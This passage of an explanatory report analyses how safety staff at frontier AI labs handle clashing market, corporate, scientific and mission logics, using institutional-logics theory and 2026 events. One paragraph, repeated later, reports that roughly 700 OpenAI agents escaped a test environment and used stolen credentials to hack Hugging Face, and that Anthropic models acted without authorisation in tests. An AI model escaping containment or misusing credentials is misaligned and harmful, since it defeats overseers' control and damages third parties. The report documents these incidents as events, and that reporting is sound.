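# How safety researchers inside commercial AI labs handle conflicting institutional logics

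## AI labs, their safety staff and the evidence about them

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each employs safety staff to study, test for or reduce the dangers of its own models. This work brings them into conflict with their employer in a fairly predictable way. For example, a lab may have set a release date for a new model when the team that tests it for dangerous abilities asks for three more weeks. Customers are waiting, and a rival has just launched. Both groups are doing their jobs, but the product managers can estimate what the delay would cost the company, while the testers can only point to a danger they have not yet ruled out.

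Sociologists of organisations would call this a clash of institutional logics, meaning shared sets of goals, standards and sources of authority that define proper conduct. How safety staff deal with the clash depends partly on their jobs and on who controls the company. Outsiders also have serious difficulty learning how staff deal with it.

### What safety staff do

Release dates affect some safety staff more than others, depending on their jobs. Alignment researchers try to make models reliably pursue the goals that people intend. Part of their work is interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. This research takes years, and a single launch seldom depends on it, so alignment researchers tend to worry about the whole course of development. Two team leaders at Anthropic publicly voiced that kind of worry in September 2026, as reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns,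 warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Evan Hubinger, the alignment science lead, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

Evaluators test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems or guiding a novice towards a biological weapon. Their results feed into the lab's safety framework, its published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. In the example, they are the ones who want three more weeks. Safeguards staff build the defences, such as filters on what a model will answer and systems that detect misuse, and their deadline is the launch itself. Policy staff draft the framework and deal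 with governments and outside assessors.

In practice one person may do several of these things. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, in a dispute that the two sides explain differently. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said that "talking to METR", an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was his job. Another, Mikita Balesni, had been working across companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, according to the researchers' letter, covered in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

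Access to the newest models varies within AI companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article about the small community that does most AI safety research.

### How the labs began and who controls them

When they were founded, all three labs named safety as one of their reasons for existing. In the early 2010s, people who hoped to build highly intelligent AI for humanity's benefit joined DeepMind in London, which could offer more resources, research time and prestige than a university, according to Transformer. Google bought the company in 2014. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit whose AI was meant to benefit everyone. Former OpenAI leaders formed Anthropic in 2021, as Newsday noted.

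For some years, commercial AI labs left room for research that was not aimed at a product. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been "relatively well-insulated" even as the commercial side grew, but he doubted that this was still the case. According to the article, the change came in about 2022, when DeepMind and OpenAI began to commercialise their work in earnest and tightened control over what staff could publish.

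OpenAI reorganised in 2025 as a public benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. It remains "technically under the control of a nonprofit" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued to undo the conversion and lost in May 2026. The jury found he had filed too late, so the verdict did not settle whether the conversion had betrayed OpenAI's original mission.

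Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its charter obliges it to weigh shareholders' interests against "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", a commitment that Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) considered more significant than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. This legal form gives directors more discretion in a takeover. The law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Twitter, whose directors in 2022 received an offer so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders, whatever they thought of the buyer. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations. The form thus protects directors who choose caution but does little to compel them to, because the company has wide leeway in how it measures the benefit, according to experts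 cited in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026).

Anthropic has added a second mechanism, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its five trustees vote a single special share that carries no financial interest and that they cannot sell. The board has seven seats, which Ortutay describes as follows:

- The trust elects three directors.
- Other shareholders elect three, and the founders hold 50.1% of those votes.
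- The trust nominates the seventh director, who may break ties, but a board committee that the founders are likely to control must consent to the appointment and to any removal.

The trust's directors form a majority on paper, but that majority depends on a seat the founders can probably block. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Even an assertive trust could offer only indirect help to an evaluation team that wants three more weeks, because trustees choose directors but, as Gadinis pointed out, cannot determine the everyday decisions of directors or management.

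Google DeepMind has no comparable structure. It is part of Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, has long been publicly traded. Google printed its motto "Don't Be Evil" prominently in its 2004 prospectus, but Ortutay observes that the motto had no legal force.

### Commercial pressure in 2026

The sums at stake grew very large during 2026. In February OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, and said in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) that meeting demand required "compute, distribution, and capital". By November its valuation was reportedly $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

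Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in June that they had taken confidential first steps towards selling shares to the public. Anthropic went first, filing its full prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and starting to trade on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The market valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

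Much of this money goes on compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run models. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) reported in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that Anthropic's prospectus lists $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases. Mowshowitz puts the company's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Commitments this large make sense only if revenue keeps rising, which requires releasing models that customers prefer to a rival's.

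The evidence does not show that a short delay could ruin OpenAI or Anthropic. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic held $131 billion in hand and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. He attributes its reported loss of about $80 billion to an accounting revaluation caused by its rising share price. Competition is the more immediate pressure. An analyst quoted by O'Brien thought that OpenAI was losing its early lead with consumers and businesses to Google and Anthropic and had few other places to find the capital it needed. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. Marks, an insider writing in a personal capacity, similarly said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

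One event from 2026 comes up repeatedly in disputes between safety staff and their employers. In July, according to ABC News, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. The break-in and unauthorised actions by Anthropic's models during tests drew new scrutiny to safety practice at both companies, and both took steps to pause training while they investigated. Nolan reports that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

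### What the evidence consists of, and how it misleads

Most of what outsiders know about safety staff comes from resignation letters, leaks, open letters and company statements. There are few academic studies. The people who write resignation letters are not a random sample of those who disagree with their employer. Researchers who leave with a public warning get news coverage, while those who win an internal argument have no reason to publicize it, and those who lose and stay have reasons to keep quiet.

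If refused objections become public more often than accepted ones, news coverage can make objections seem to fail more often than they do. In a hypothetical example, safety staff at a lab raise 100 objections in a year, and managers accept 70 and refuse 30. Three of the refusals lead to public quarrels, and only one of the acceptances becomes public. Newspaper readers then conclude from these four cases that 75% of objections fail, when the true rate is 30%.

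Confidentiality causes much of this filtering. A successful objection usually concerns an unreleased product, a weakness that attackers could exploit or a plan that the company dropped, and employees are not allowed to discuss any of these. An unannounced delay leaves no public record. Confidentiality also hides failures. Some employees who lose the argument leave quietly, and some have signed a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which an employee promises not to criticise the company. In the invented example, the public hears of only three refusals out of thirty. The record can therefore exaggerate the share of objections that fail while understating the number that fail, so no simple discount will correct it.

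A public resignation is also better evidence of what lab staff believe than of how the labs behave. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly". Hubinger and Marks, who were staying, endorsed part of what he wrote. Their support makes it hard to doubt that senior people at Anthropic believe AI could cause human extinction. It does not establish that the companies were acting irresponsibly, because that depends on what either could have done differently.

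More than 1,300 employees across the frontier labs signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Signing a letter shows an employee's opinion but little about what they do when a launch is due. Surveys have the same limit. The 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, by the research group AI Impacts, covered machine learning researchers in general. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of AI advances causing human extinction or something similarly severe, but these estimates cannot show how safety staff at a company handle a disagreement with its managers.

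Company statements are also partial, but because a firm chooses which of its motives to mention. OpenAI's stock-market plans are a mild example. When it announced its filing in June, the company said some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company". Later that month, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was holding out for a trillion-dollar valuation. In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year and spoke of what "safety and alignment" would require, according to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026). All of these reasons may be true. But a reader who saw only the last would conclude that safety had delayed the listing, and outsiders cannot tell how much safety affected the decision.

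What a company says also depends on its audience. A prospectus is firmer evidence than an interview because the company can be held liable for misstatements, but it writes the prospectus for investors. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The company has good reason to stress that willingness when it addresses recruits and regulators.

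Labs screen even the research they publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combed papers for unflattering implications, and that the prospect of refusal influenced which projects people took on. A former researcher there said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. This evidence is thin, since it comes from former staff of one company. The first spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, which would also deter others from providing better evidence.

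Outside investigators can check a company's account, within limits that the company sets. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, to analyse the Hugging Face incident but to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR still found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, whereas people had previously believed that one or two had, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Such investigators also have ties to the labs. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs, according to Transformer, which itself shares a major funder with much of the AI safety field.

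The record is also uneven across companies. Nolan notes that before Coxon left, Anthropic had largely avoided public rebukes from departing researchers, and most of the criticism had fallen on OpenAI. OpenAI may treat its safety staff worse, but disputes there also attract more reporters because it makes ChatGPT. Anthropic was founded by former OpenAI leaders, and people who join it may be more willing to trust its managers or less willing to embarrass them. Coxon, who had seen both companies, thought that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" and that Anthropic's understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first". If he is right, staff could be silent at OpenAI because they give the risks little thought, and at Anthropic because they are resigned to the race. A pattern documented at OpenAI therefore can't be assumed to hold without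 separate evidence at Anthropic, or at Google DeepMind, where a safety team is a small part of a much larger corporation.

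## Institutional logics and which of them meet in an AI lab

A product manager and an evaluator may agree on every fact about a model but disagree about whether to test it for three more weeks, because they differ on what counts as a good reason to wait. The theory of institutional logics attributes this difference to the markets, professions and other spheres of society beyond the company, where people learn what a good reason is.

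### What an institutional logic is

Roger Friedland and Robert Alford first fully formulated the idea in a 1991 essay. They defined a logic as "a set of material practices and symbolic constructions" that supplies an institution's organising principles. They described the logic of capitalism, for example, as accumulation and the commodification of human activity, meaning that more and more of what people do acquires a price. Berg Johansen and Waldorff (2015), in *What are Institutional Logics*, point out that the essay gave later researchers little help in identifying logics.

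In *Defining the Interinstitutional System*, Thornton, Ocasio and Lounsbury (2012) define logics as "socially constructed, historical patterns of cultural symbols and material practices", along with the beliefs and values by which people make a living, organise their time and make sense of their daily activity. They list seven institutional orders (family, community, religion, state, market, profession and corporation) and describe each under the same headings. For instance, a profession's legitimacy rests on personal expertise, and a corporation's on the firm's market position. These descriptions are ideal types, simplified forms that researchers can compare with real cases, and no company is expected to follow only one.

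An interest is what someone stands to gain, while a logic affects what counts as a gain and which gains a person can respectably mention in a meeting. An employee whose shares will rise at launch, for example, has an interest in launching. Friedland (2012), in *Book review*, recalls that he and Alford were writing against the habit of explaining everything by interest and power. Thornton and Ocasio's study of American higher-education publishers shows what the concept of a logic can add. When a market logic displaced an editorial one, publishers made about as many acquisitions as before, but the meaning and consequences of an acquisition changed, according to Thornton, Ocasio and Lounsbury (2015), in *The Institutional Logics Perspective*. The factors that determined when a publisher replaced its chief executive also changed.

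An institutional logic spans many organisations, whereas organisational culture belongs to a single one. An evaluator who moves from OpenAI to a university can still expect colleagues to ask whether an experiment had a proper control. In the 2012 scheme's table, organisational culture is only one entry, the informal way a corporation controls its members.

An ideology is a doctrine about how people should arrange society. Friedland and Alford counted democracy among their institutional orders, but Thornton, Ocasio and Lounsbury removed it because they considered it an ideology, comparable to socialism, since a state and a company can both be run more or less democratically. By the same reasoning, the belief that advanced AI could end humanity is not itself a logic, but it becomes part of one when the people who hold it also share practices, recognised authorities and ways of earning standing.

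### Five logics in a lab

Five of the seven orders bear directly on a frontier lab. In the table, the scientific profession and the mission community are local versions of the general scheme's profession and community.

| Logic | Goal | Source of authority | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Profit | Shareholders and investors | Valuation, revenue |
| Corporation | A larger and stronger firm | Top management | Market position, plans met on time |
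| Scientific profession | Reliable knowledge, and a reputation for producing it | Expert peers | Findings that survive other researchers' scrutiny |
| Mission community | Advanced AI without catastrophe | Shared values and trusted members | Lower risk to humanity, standing among fellow members |
| State | Public safety and national advantage | Law and officials | Compliance, harm prevented |

The mission community, the least familiar of these, consists of people who took up AI safety because they feared a catastrophe. Many are connected to the effective altruism movement. The community has its own funders, training programmes and forums. Transformer reports that one funder, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, and that applications to one training programme, MATS, rose roughly twentyfold in three years. To join the Alignment Forum,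 where many of these researchers publish, a newcomer must earn the trust of existing members. Working on alignment for a living is not enough, so a lab cannot give its own staff this standing.

Co-authorship data also suggest that safety researchers form a distinct community. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* examined 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 on AI safety or on AI ethics, a neighbouring field concerned with present harms such as bias, and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. This is good evidence of a boundary between safety and ethics researchers, but the study did not examine commercial staff, so it cannot show a boundary between them and the safety researchers in their own companies.

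The mission community and the scientific profession often support the same request, but they can disagree about peer review. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) notes that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference exclusively its own and that its newest work often appears as preprints and blog posts. One reason is urgency. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a delay he likened to three years in other fields. People who expect superintelligence soon may think there isn't time for slow review, while scientists trained elsewhere may give unreviewed findings little weight. Safety staff can therefore face a conflict of logics even without commercial pressure.

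The market and mission logics can give opposite answers about the three-week delay, even when both use the same probability of an accident, because they count different people's losses. Suppose that waiting would cost the lab $30 million in lost sales, and that the extra tests would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident that would cost the company $10 billion and the world as a whole $1 trillion. Under the market logic, the expected loss from launching now is a thousandth of $10 billion, or $10 million. That is less than $30 million, so the lab should launch. Under the mission logic, the expected loss is a thousandth of $1 trillion, or $1 billion, so the lab should wait.

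A scientist would ask where the 1-in-1,000 figure came from. If nobody has measured it, that is a reason to run the tests. If three weeks of testing could not change the estimate, the scientist has no professional reason to wait, however frightening the accident. Under the corporation's logic, the main questions are who has the authority to move the date and whether the evaluators went through the proper channel. The chief executive can legitimately approve a delay, but evaluators who force one by leaking their worries are being insubordinate. A government official would want to know whether the law or an agreement with the government requires the tests, and perhaps whether a foreign rival would gain from the delay.

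Each of these logics can lead to different decisions in different circumstances. Investors may want to wait if an accident would spoil a share sale. A member of the mission community may want to launch for fear that a less careful rival will otherwise take the lead. Marks at Anthropic said this fear keeps companies building. An outsider therefore cannot tell from a vote on a delay alone which logic guided it. The voter's stated reasons are better evidence, though people also choose reasons to suit their audience.

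### Hybrid organisations and Besharov and Smith's grid

Every company is subject to several logics, if only because it must obey the law, but a hybrid organisation builds two or more of them into its core. Berg Johansen and Waldorff's review includes French enterprises that hire unemployed people to train them, and microfinance lenders that must be both banks and development agencies. Neither could achieve its purpose with one logic alone. Hybrids commonly handle the tension either by putting each logic in its own department, as when a lab sets up a separate safety team, or by blending them in shared practices, as when a lab makes product engineers responsible for safety tests.

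Researchers long disagreed about whether mixing logics leads to conflict and collapse or to resilience and invention. Besharov and Smith (2014), in *Multiple Institutional Logics in Organizations*, proposed that the answer depends on two dimensions. Centrality is how far several logics, rather than just one, shape the core of how an organisation works. Compatibility is how far the logics imply consistent actions. Combining the two dimensions gives four types of organisation.

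| | Compatible logics | Incompatible logics |
|---|---|---|
| Several logics are central | Aligned: little conflict | Contested: extensive conflict |
| One logic is central | Dominant: almost no conflict | Estranged: moderate conflict |

("Aligned" here does not refer to the alignment of AI models.) In an estranged organisation, the weaker logic is still incompatible with the stronger one, but its supporters lack the means to win, so conflict is milder than in a contested organisation. A fall in open conflict at a lab could therefore mean that its logics have become more compatible or that safety staff have lost influence.

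A Swedish study shows how a logic can remain peripheral even when official policy favours it. In 2013 the Stockholm region began paying spine surgery clinics a single sum for a year of each patient's care, including rehabilitation, plus an amount that depended on the pain the patient reported. The contract was meant to encourage different professions to work together. *Centrality and compatibility of institutional logics when introducing value-based reimbursement* (Eriksson, Levin and Nedlund, 2021) draws on 41 interviews at the four clinics involved. Surgeons had helped design the scheme and sat in management at every clinic, and their logic dominated. The nurses' logic was compatible with it but peripheral, since nurses took over tasks so that surgeons could operate more. Physiotherapists had no seat in management and struggled to justify the cost of better physiotherapy, although the clinics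 gave their work more attention once bills for outside treatment arrived.

Safety evaluators at a lab could be in the same position as the physiotherapists. The lab may call their work essential in a published policy, but how central it is depends on whether they help set the launch date or learn of it afterwards.

### Where the three labs fall

Using the grid requires choosing which logics to compare, and for safety staff the most important pair is usually the market and the mission. On that pair, Anthropic looks contested. The mission is more central than at an ordinary company because it is written into the charter and a trust with no financial stake elects some of the directors. It is doubtful that the two logics are compatible, because senior safety staff still at the company have said publicly that it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, while the company keeps building towards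 it. The mission may be less central than this placement suggests, however. The founders can probably block the trust's majority, so the mission's place may depend more on what a few people believe than on the company's structure.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose mission was central and which had almost nothing to sell. It now seems to be somewhere between contested and estranged. A nonprofit still has formal control, but former staff describe tighter review of what researchers publish, and the company fired three safety researchers in October 2026 for disputed reasons. These facts are consistent with the mission becoming less central, but an outsider might see the same things at a company where the mission still mattered enough to cause serious fights. Much of the evidence also comes from people who left.

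How Google DeepMind is classified depends on where one draws the boundary of the organisation. Within Alphabet, safety research is a small activity beside advertising and cloud computing, which suggests an estranged organisation. Within DeepMind, which attracted researchers by offering them time to pursue questions such as alignment, scientific and mission logics may be much more central. Transformer reported that DeepMind was pulling back from some of its interpretability work. That decision could have been a scientific judgement rather than a sign of commercial logic gaining ground, since some safety researchers had themselves criticised that line of work. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided".

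Two labs in the same box of the grid may also feel quite different to work in. Besides incompatibility, Raynard (2016), in *Deconstructing Complexity*, considers whether people have settled which logic takes priority and whether the logics apply to the same decisions. If everyone in a lab knows that evaluators can stop a launch for a defined list of dangers, the lab's goals are as incompatible as they would be without that rule, but people have less to argue about at each launch. Labs can also move around the grid. Besharov and Smith (2025), in *Reflections on the 2024 AMR Decade Award*, report that research since their original paper has paid more attention to change, and OpenAI's history suggests why placing a lab only once would be misleading.

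### How researchers identify logics

These placements rest on public facts and judgement. Sociologists have more systematic methods, which Trish Reay and Candace Jones sorted into three kinds. Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, explain how each might apply to AI:

- In pattern matching, the researcher compares an organisation's practices with the ideal types, for example by asking who has the right to make a decision and on what grounds.
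- In pattern deduction, the researcher decides in advance which words indicate each logic, such as "value for money" for the market, and counts them in documents.
- In pattern induction, the researcher interviews and observes people without fixed categories and lets the logics emerge from what they say and do.

Frontier labs are easiest to study with the second method, because they publish a great deal of text, and hardest to study with the third, because few let a sociologist sit in on launch meetings. But word counts measure what a company chooses to write. Almost any lab would look devoted to the market if judged by its prospectus, and to the mission if judged by its safety framework.

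Sarkar and Faik try to address this problem with a five-step procedure for analysing the organisational decisions behind alignment, such as who rates a model's answers and which principles the model should follow. An analyst identifies the main logics, examines how they relate, traces the pressure they put on outside fields such as education, traces the pressure outsiders put on the organisation, and then identifies which social harms may follow. The second step is the most relevant to safety staff. It distinguishes a hybrid logic, in which a secondary logic guides decisions, from a hijacked logic, in which the organisation uses the language of the secondary logic to persuade people but decides by the dominant one.

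To tell them apart, the analyst first sets aside decisions where the secondary logic could not sensibly apply, such as asking the public to vote on a numerical setting in a training run. For the remaining decisions, Sarkar and Faik look for three signs of a true hybrid: the secondary logic lasts over time, it shapes core practices such as evaluation and accountability, and the organisation has a credible way of settling conflicts. Durability does not distinguish the three frontier labs, since all of them have professed a safety mission from the start. Integration into core practices is harder to establish, because a safety framework is weak evidence if the lab doesn't follow it. Conflict resolution is probably the most informative sign, because assessing it requires finding out who decides when the evaluators and the launch team can't agree.

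The test may be too easy to pass. Sarkar and Faik work through only one case, a hypothetical university that buys an AI tutoring system. They classify its market and professional logics as a true hybrid partly because the contract is long. But a long contract shows that the commercial relationship will last, and is little evidence that professional teaching standards will. They also cite the market motive for buying the system as evidence that the two logics are well integrated, though it seems to be evidence only of the market logic. An analyst who applied the test this generously to a frontier lab would classify almost any combination of logics there as a hybrid.

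A paper at the American Sociological Association's 2026 meeting questions whether safety staff should be sorted into established logics at all. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* describes AI safety as a "space between fields", where universities, companies, nonprofits and governments exchange people, money and prestige. It draws on three studies:

- An analysis of technical experiments examines how researchers make speculative dangers tangible, for instance through small-scale simulations, stress tests and demonstrations that a behaviour can occur at all.
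- A map of collaborations shows individuals with mixed credentials connecting academic and for-profit institutions.
- A study of job advertisements examines how organisations describe themselves and the people they want, when the work itself is still poorly defined.

The paper treats the field's contradictions as productive rather than as signs of immaturity or deception. This fits Roytburg and Miller's data better than it may appear to. Safety researchers can have few ties to ethics researchers and many to companies. The paper also argues that an evaluator who is credible to both scientists and executives may be useful to a lab because of that ambiguity, which the grid tends to hide. However, a job advertisement and a list of co-authors cannot show whether the ambiguity still helps when one side wants to launch within days.

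### Whether anything can count as a logic

One possible objection is that researchers could find a logic anywhere, and some of the theory's founders share this worry. Friedland complained of a "bewildering array" of social forms that researchers had labelled as logics, and warned that they might be renaming conflicts that earlier scholars had described. Thornton and Ocasio (2008), in *Institutional Logics*, listed studies of subjects from French cuisine to accounting firms, then asked what a logic was, given such diversity. Berg Johansen and Waldorff found studies that identified a "seeing the whole person" logic in public housing organisations and a "formalist" logic in French industrial design. Sarkar and Faik refer to a "safety logic", which is not among the seven orders and which they do not define under the usual headings.

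Thornton, Ocasio and Lounsbury reply that a typology must make claims that evidence could refute. Some studies meet that standard. Thornton and colleagues report that research on Spanish manufacturing between 1994 and 2000 found firms significantly less inclined to cut their workforce in regions where state and family logics were stronger. If firms under similar market pressure had cut jobs at similar rates in every region, that would have counted against the claim that logics have an influence beyond market pressure.

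The logics could be tested in the same way in AI labs, because each implies different behaviour. If scientific professional norms guide evaluators, they would object to a badly designed test even when its result supports delay. If only the mission guides them, they would let a flawed but alarming result pass. If financial interest guides them, objections would become rarer among staff whose shares are about to become saleable. The logics in the table are useful for organising the evidence, but their causal influence has not been shown because nobody has published such a comparison.

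The theory has more difficulty with power. A chief executive may succeed in overruling the evaluators simply because he or she has the power to dismiss them, whatever anyone thinks a good reason is. Thornton, Ocasio and Lounsbury acknowledge that the treatment of power is arguably the most prominent criticism of their approach. They answer that logics determine which uses of power people accept as legitimate, but concede that research on this is very limited. Knowing the logics is also not enough to predict what an organisation will do. *From safety science to operational reality*, a study of patient safety in healthcare, notes that organisations facing the same competing demands respond differently: some resist them, some adopt them selectively and some combine them. The theory is better at explaining why an argument about a launch takes the form it does than at predicting who will win.

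### Whether safety and commerce conflict

Some lab executives deny that there is a conflict to manage. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 OpenAI essay, Sam Altman called it "a false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capabilities separately, and said that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. If he is right, the market and the mission are compatible, and the labs belong among the aligned organisations.

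There is much truth in this. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the main alignment techniques, trains a model to give answers that human raters prefer. It made language models less likely to produce abuse and much easier to use, which helped turn them into products. Customers have their own reasons to want an AI agent that follows instructions and does not delete their files. Revenue also pays for the models that safety researchers study. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to be in industry to work on the most advanced systems.

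But these examples concern research whose results serve both purposes. Compatibility in Besharov and Smith's sense requires the logics to imply consistent actions, and many decisions in a lab involve something that can't serve both purposes at once. Chips that are running safety tests can't serve customers, and a launch can't happen both this week and in three weeks. Roytburg and Miller describe a similar choice inside the product, where a model that can't complete a request without some risk of harm must either try or refuse. They argue that market forces favour usefulness and leave harm as an externality, meaning that it falls on people outside the transaction. In the example of the delay, the externality is the gap between $10 billion and $1 trillion. A company that cares only about its own losses will take some precautions, but fewer than the public would want.

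Altman's essay leaves room for conflict, since it also called for safety progress to increase relative to progress in capabilities, which would be unnecessary if the two always advanced together. Transformer makes the harsher charge that companies engage in "safety-washing": they warn of catastrophe, present themselves as the responsible developers, and use the danger as a reason to build faster. Bad faith is difficult to prove, because an executive could sincerely believe that a careful company must stay in the lead. But even when sincere, that belief lets commercial success count as a safety measure, which makes it hard for an evaluator to argue that any particular launch should wait.

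A long period of calm would not show that a lab's logics are compatible. In Alberta, Canada, doctors and a government that wanted more businesslike healthcare worked together for years despite holding different logics, with power divided between them. Colleagues at a lab can do the same. Compatibility probably varies more between jobs than between companies. An alignment researcher whose method also improves the product may rarely have to choose between the market and the mission, while an evaluator at the same lab has to ask for time that the launch team wants to spend differently.

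## Individual responses to conflicting logics and the argument for working inside

Faced with the same launch date, one evaluator at a lab may shorten the tests and think no more about it, while another refuses to sign the report. Besharov and Smith's grid classifies organisations, so it cannot explain why colleagues differ. *Embedded in Hybrid Contexts* (Pache and Santos, 2013) attributes the difference to how strongly each person adheres to each competing logic.

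### Pache and Santos's model

ESSEC Business School's *Impact investing*, which summarises later work by Pache, Santos and Arthur Gautier, describes a person as a novice in a logic, familiar with it or identified with it. A novice knows almost nothing about the logic. Someone familiar with it knows it well from experience but thinks of it and acts on it only some of the time. Someone identified with it has that experience and also a strong emotional and ideological attachment to it. A person has a separate degree of adherence to each logic, so an engineer who has spent ten years in online advertising may be identified with the market and a novice in the mission community's way of thinking. A researcher fresh from an AI safety training programme may be the reverse.

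The table defines the model's five possible responses, following *Unraveling institutional complexity in engaged education practices* (Tijsma, Demeijer and colleagues, 2024). Two of the examples concern Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for Anthropic and explained why in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025). Carlsmith reports the facts himself but does not use the sociologists' labels, so applying them to him is an inference. The other three examples are invented.

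| Response | Meaning | Example from a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | No reaction, because the person is unaware of the logic's influence | An engineer treats a request for more tests purely as a scheduling problem (invented) |
| Compliance | Full adoption of a logic's values, norms and practices | An evaluator comes to believe that the launch date should decide how much to test (invented) |
| Defiance, or resistance | Explicit rejection of a logic | A researcher refuses company shares so as not to profit from a launch (invented) |
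| Compartmentalisation | Deliberate separation of two logics | Carlsmith clears writing about his Anthropic work with the company but publishes his other views on AI without its approval (reported; label inferred) |
| Combination | An attempt to blend the values, norms and practices of two logics | Carlsmith helps design the character of a commercial product in the hope of making advanced AI safer (reported; label inferred) |

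Compliance here means adopting a logic's standards, not just doing what one is told. An evaluator who shortens the tests under protest has obeyed a manager without adopting the market's standards, but an outsider who sees only the shortened tests can't tell that. Compartmentalisation differs from decoupling, which is a gap between policy and practice, because someone who compartmentalises sincerely follows both logics at different times.

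Ignorance is probably uncommon in frontier labs by now. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has interviewed lab researchers off the record, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that most people she knew in the industry expected mass job losses within a few years. When she asked what they would advise an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all of them had no idea. These people have considered what their work may do to others, although fear for jobs is not the same as fear of a catastrophe.

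Pache and Santos predict a person's response to two conflicting logics from how strongly the person adheres to each. As Tijsma and colleagues summarise the model, people who identify with one logic and know little of the other will comply with the first, while people who identify with both will most likely try to combine them. Under this model, a researcher who believes deeply in both the safety mission and the company will most likely look for work that serves both.

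Later research complicates that prediction. Gautier, Pache and Santos interviewed 14 wealthy people about impact investing, in which an investor accepts a lower return in exchange for a social benefit. One ignored the practice, seven rejected it and kept their giving and investing strictly separate, and six had adopted it or were willing to. According to ESSEC Business School, the adopters were familiar with giving or investing but not strongly attached to either, and strong attachment was an obstacle. Perhaps attachment to one logic prevents blending while attachment to both encourages it, but 14 cases are too few to show this. The finding may not carry over to labs, because the interviewees were spending their own money and had no manager to satisfy. If it does, a company that recruits the most committed members of the mission community is recruiting the people least willing to compromise.

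Tijsma and colleagues found a different pattern among 13 teachers in Amsterdam whose students worked on social problems with outside partners. Teachers whose aims matched the dominant market and corporate logics experienced no conflict. Those who cared more about the public good had to compartmentalise the dominant logics, combine them with their own or partly reject them to protect their own. By analogy, a lab executive who denies that safety and commerce conflict may be reporting their own experience accurately, while safety staff at the same lab deal with the conflict every week.

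### Separating and connecting logics in daily work

The same person can keep two logics apart and connect them within a single day. For *Reinsurance Trading in Lloyd's of London*, Smets, Jarzabkowski and colleagues spent a year observing how people do this. Lloyd's is a market where underwriters from competing firms sell reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Their firms expect profit, while the Lloyd's community expects loyalty and favours. The researchers describe three techniques through "Tim", a composite underwriter whose day they assembled from their field notes.

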